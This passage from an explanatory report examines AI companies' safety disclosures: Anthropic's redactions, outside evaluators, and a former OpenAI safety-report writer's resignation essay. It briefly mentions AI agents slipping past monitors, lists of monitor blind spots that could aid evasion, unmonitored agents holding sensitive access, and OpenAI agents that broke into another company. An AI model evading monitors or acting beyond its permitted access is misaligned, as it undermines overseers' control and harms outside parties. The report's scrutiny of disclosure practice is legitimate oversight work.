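Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. The Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Her argument still leaves room for useful checks. Auditors can already check whether a company kept a concrete promise, such as monitoring every internal agent or testing a model before a given date, even though nobody knows how to audit the claim that a model is safe.

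### The case for withholding it

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is strongest for instructions that would help someone make a weapon. It also applies to monitoring, because a list of what the monitors miss would help a dishonest employee avoid them, and perhaps a future model trained on the list. But the danger shrinks once the company fixes the fault, so this is usually a reason to delay publication rather than withhold the evidence permanently. Google's account of its training mistake shows that a company can describe a repaired fault in some detail.

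Anthropic told METR that its November redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might withhold such information because it believes careless rivals are dangerous or because it wants to stay ahead of them. Either motive would lead it to redact the same passages, so the redactions don't show which was at work.

This reason conflicts directly with Cotra's first benefit, since she wants rivals to learn from one another's disclosures. The conflict is less serious when safety evidence can be separated from know-how. An example of an agent slipping past a monitor would probably do little to help a rival train a better model, while data on which research tasks AI now does well might help a lot. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for the October examples than for most of what Anthropic removed in November.

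Requiring companies to publish every bad result could also make them less willing to look for problems, as Anthropic's old promise to pause may have done. So far Anthropic has published some very unflattering facts anyway. Thezvi's commentary on the August report has section headings about direct training on misaligned behavior and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Embedded evaluators are a compromise in which a few outsiders see confidential information and everyone else relies on their conclusions. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. Readers would have less need to trust one team of evaluators if a second team could repeat its tests.

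### A report writer leaves OpenAI

Employees are another source on what documents leave out. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned, and on October 3, 2026, published an essay in The Atlantic saying the company's "culture is broken".

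Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the main passages. Robinson wrote that OpenAI worked by trial and error, releasing systems and then fixing what went wrong. He said this guaranteed failures, which would grow as the systems improved. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, but he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had the chance to consider big changes. He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", much as Cotra and METR had found the methods immature.

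OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said OpenAI paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, and that it was strengthening its test environments, improving real-time monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. The Astra pause supports part of this, but OpenAI also slowed its research because its agents had broken into another company, which is the pattern Robinson described. Pusateri's statement, as quoted, doesn't address how the safety reports affected decisions.

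Robinson was unusually well placed to know whether a bad finding ever delayed a launch or led to a new safeguard. In the quoted passages, he doesn't accuse OpenAI of publishing false results. Consistent with his complaint, the reports could have been accurate but had little influence on a company rushing toward its next release, which would make them symbolic. They could also have improved individual launches while the wider culture stayed the same.

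One resignation can't show which is true. People who leave in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay, whose pay and shares often depend on the company's success. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone. His account would reveal more about the reports if he named a launch, the finding that should have changed it and the person who decided to go ahead. Other staff could then confirm or dispute it, and investigators with subpoena power would know which records to request.
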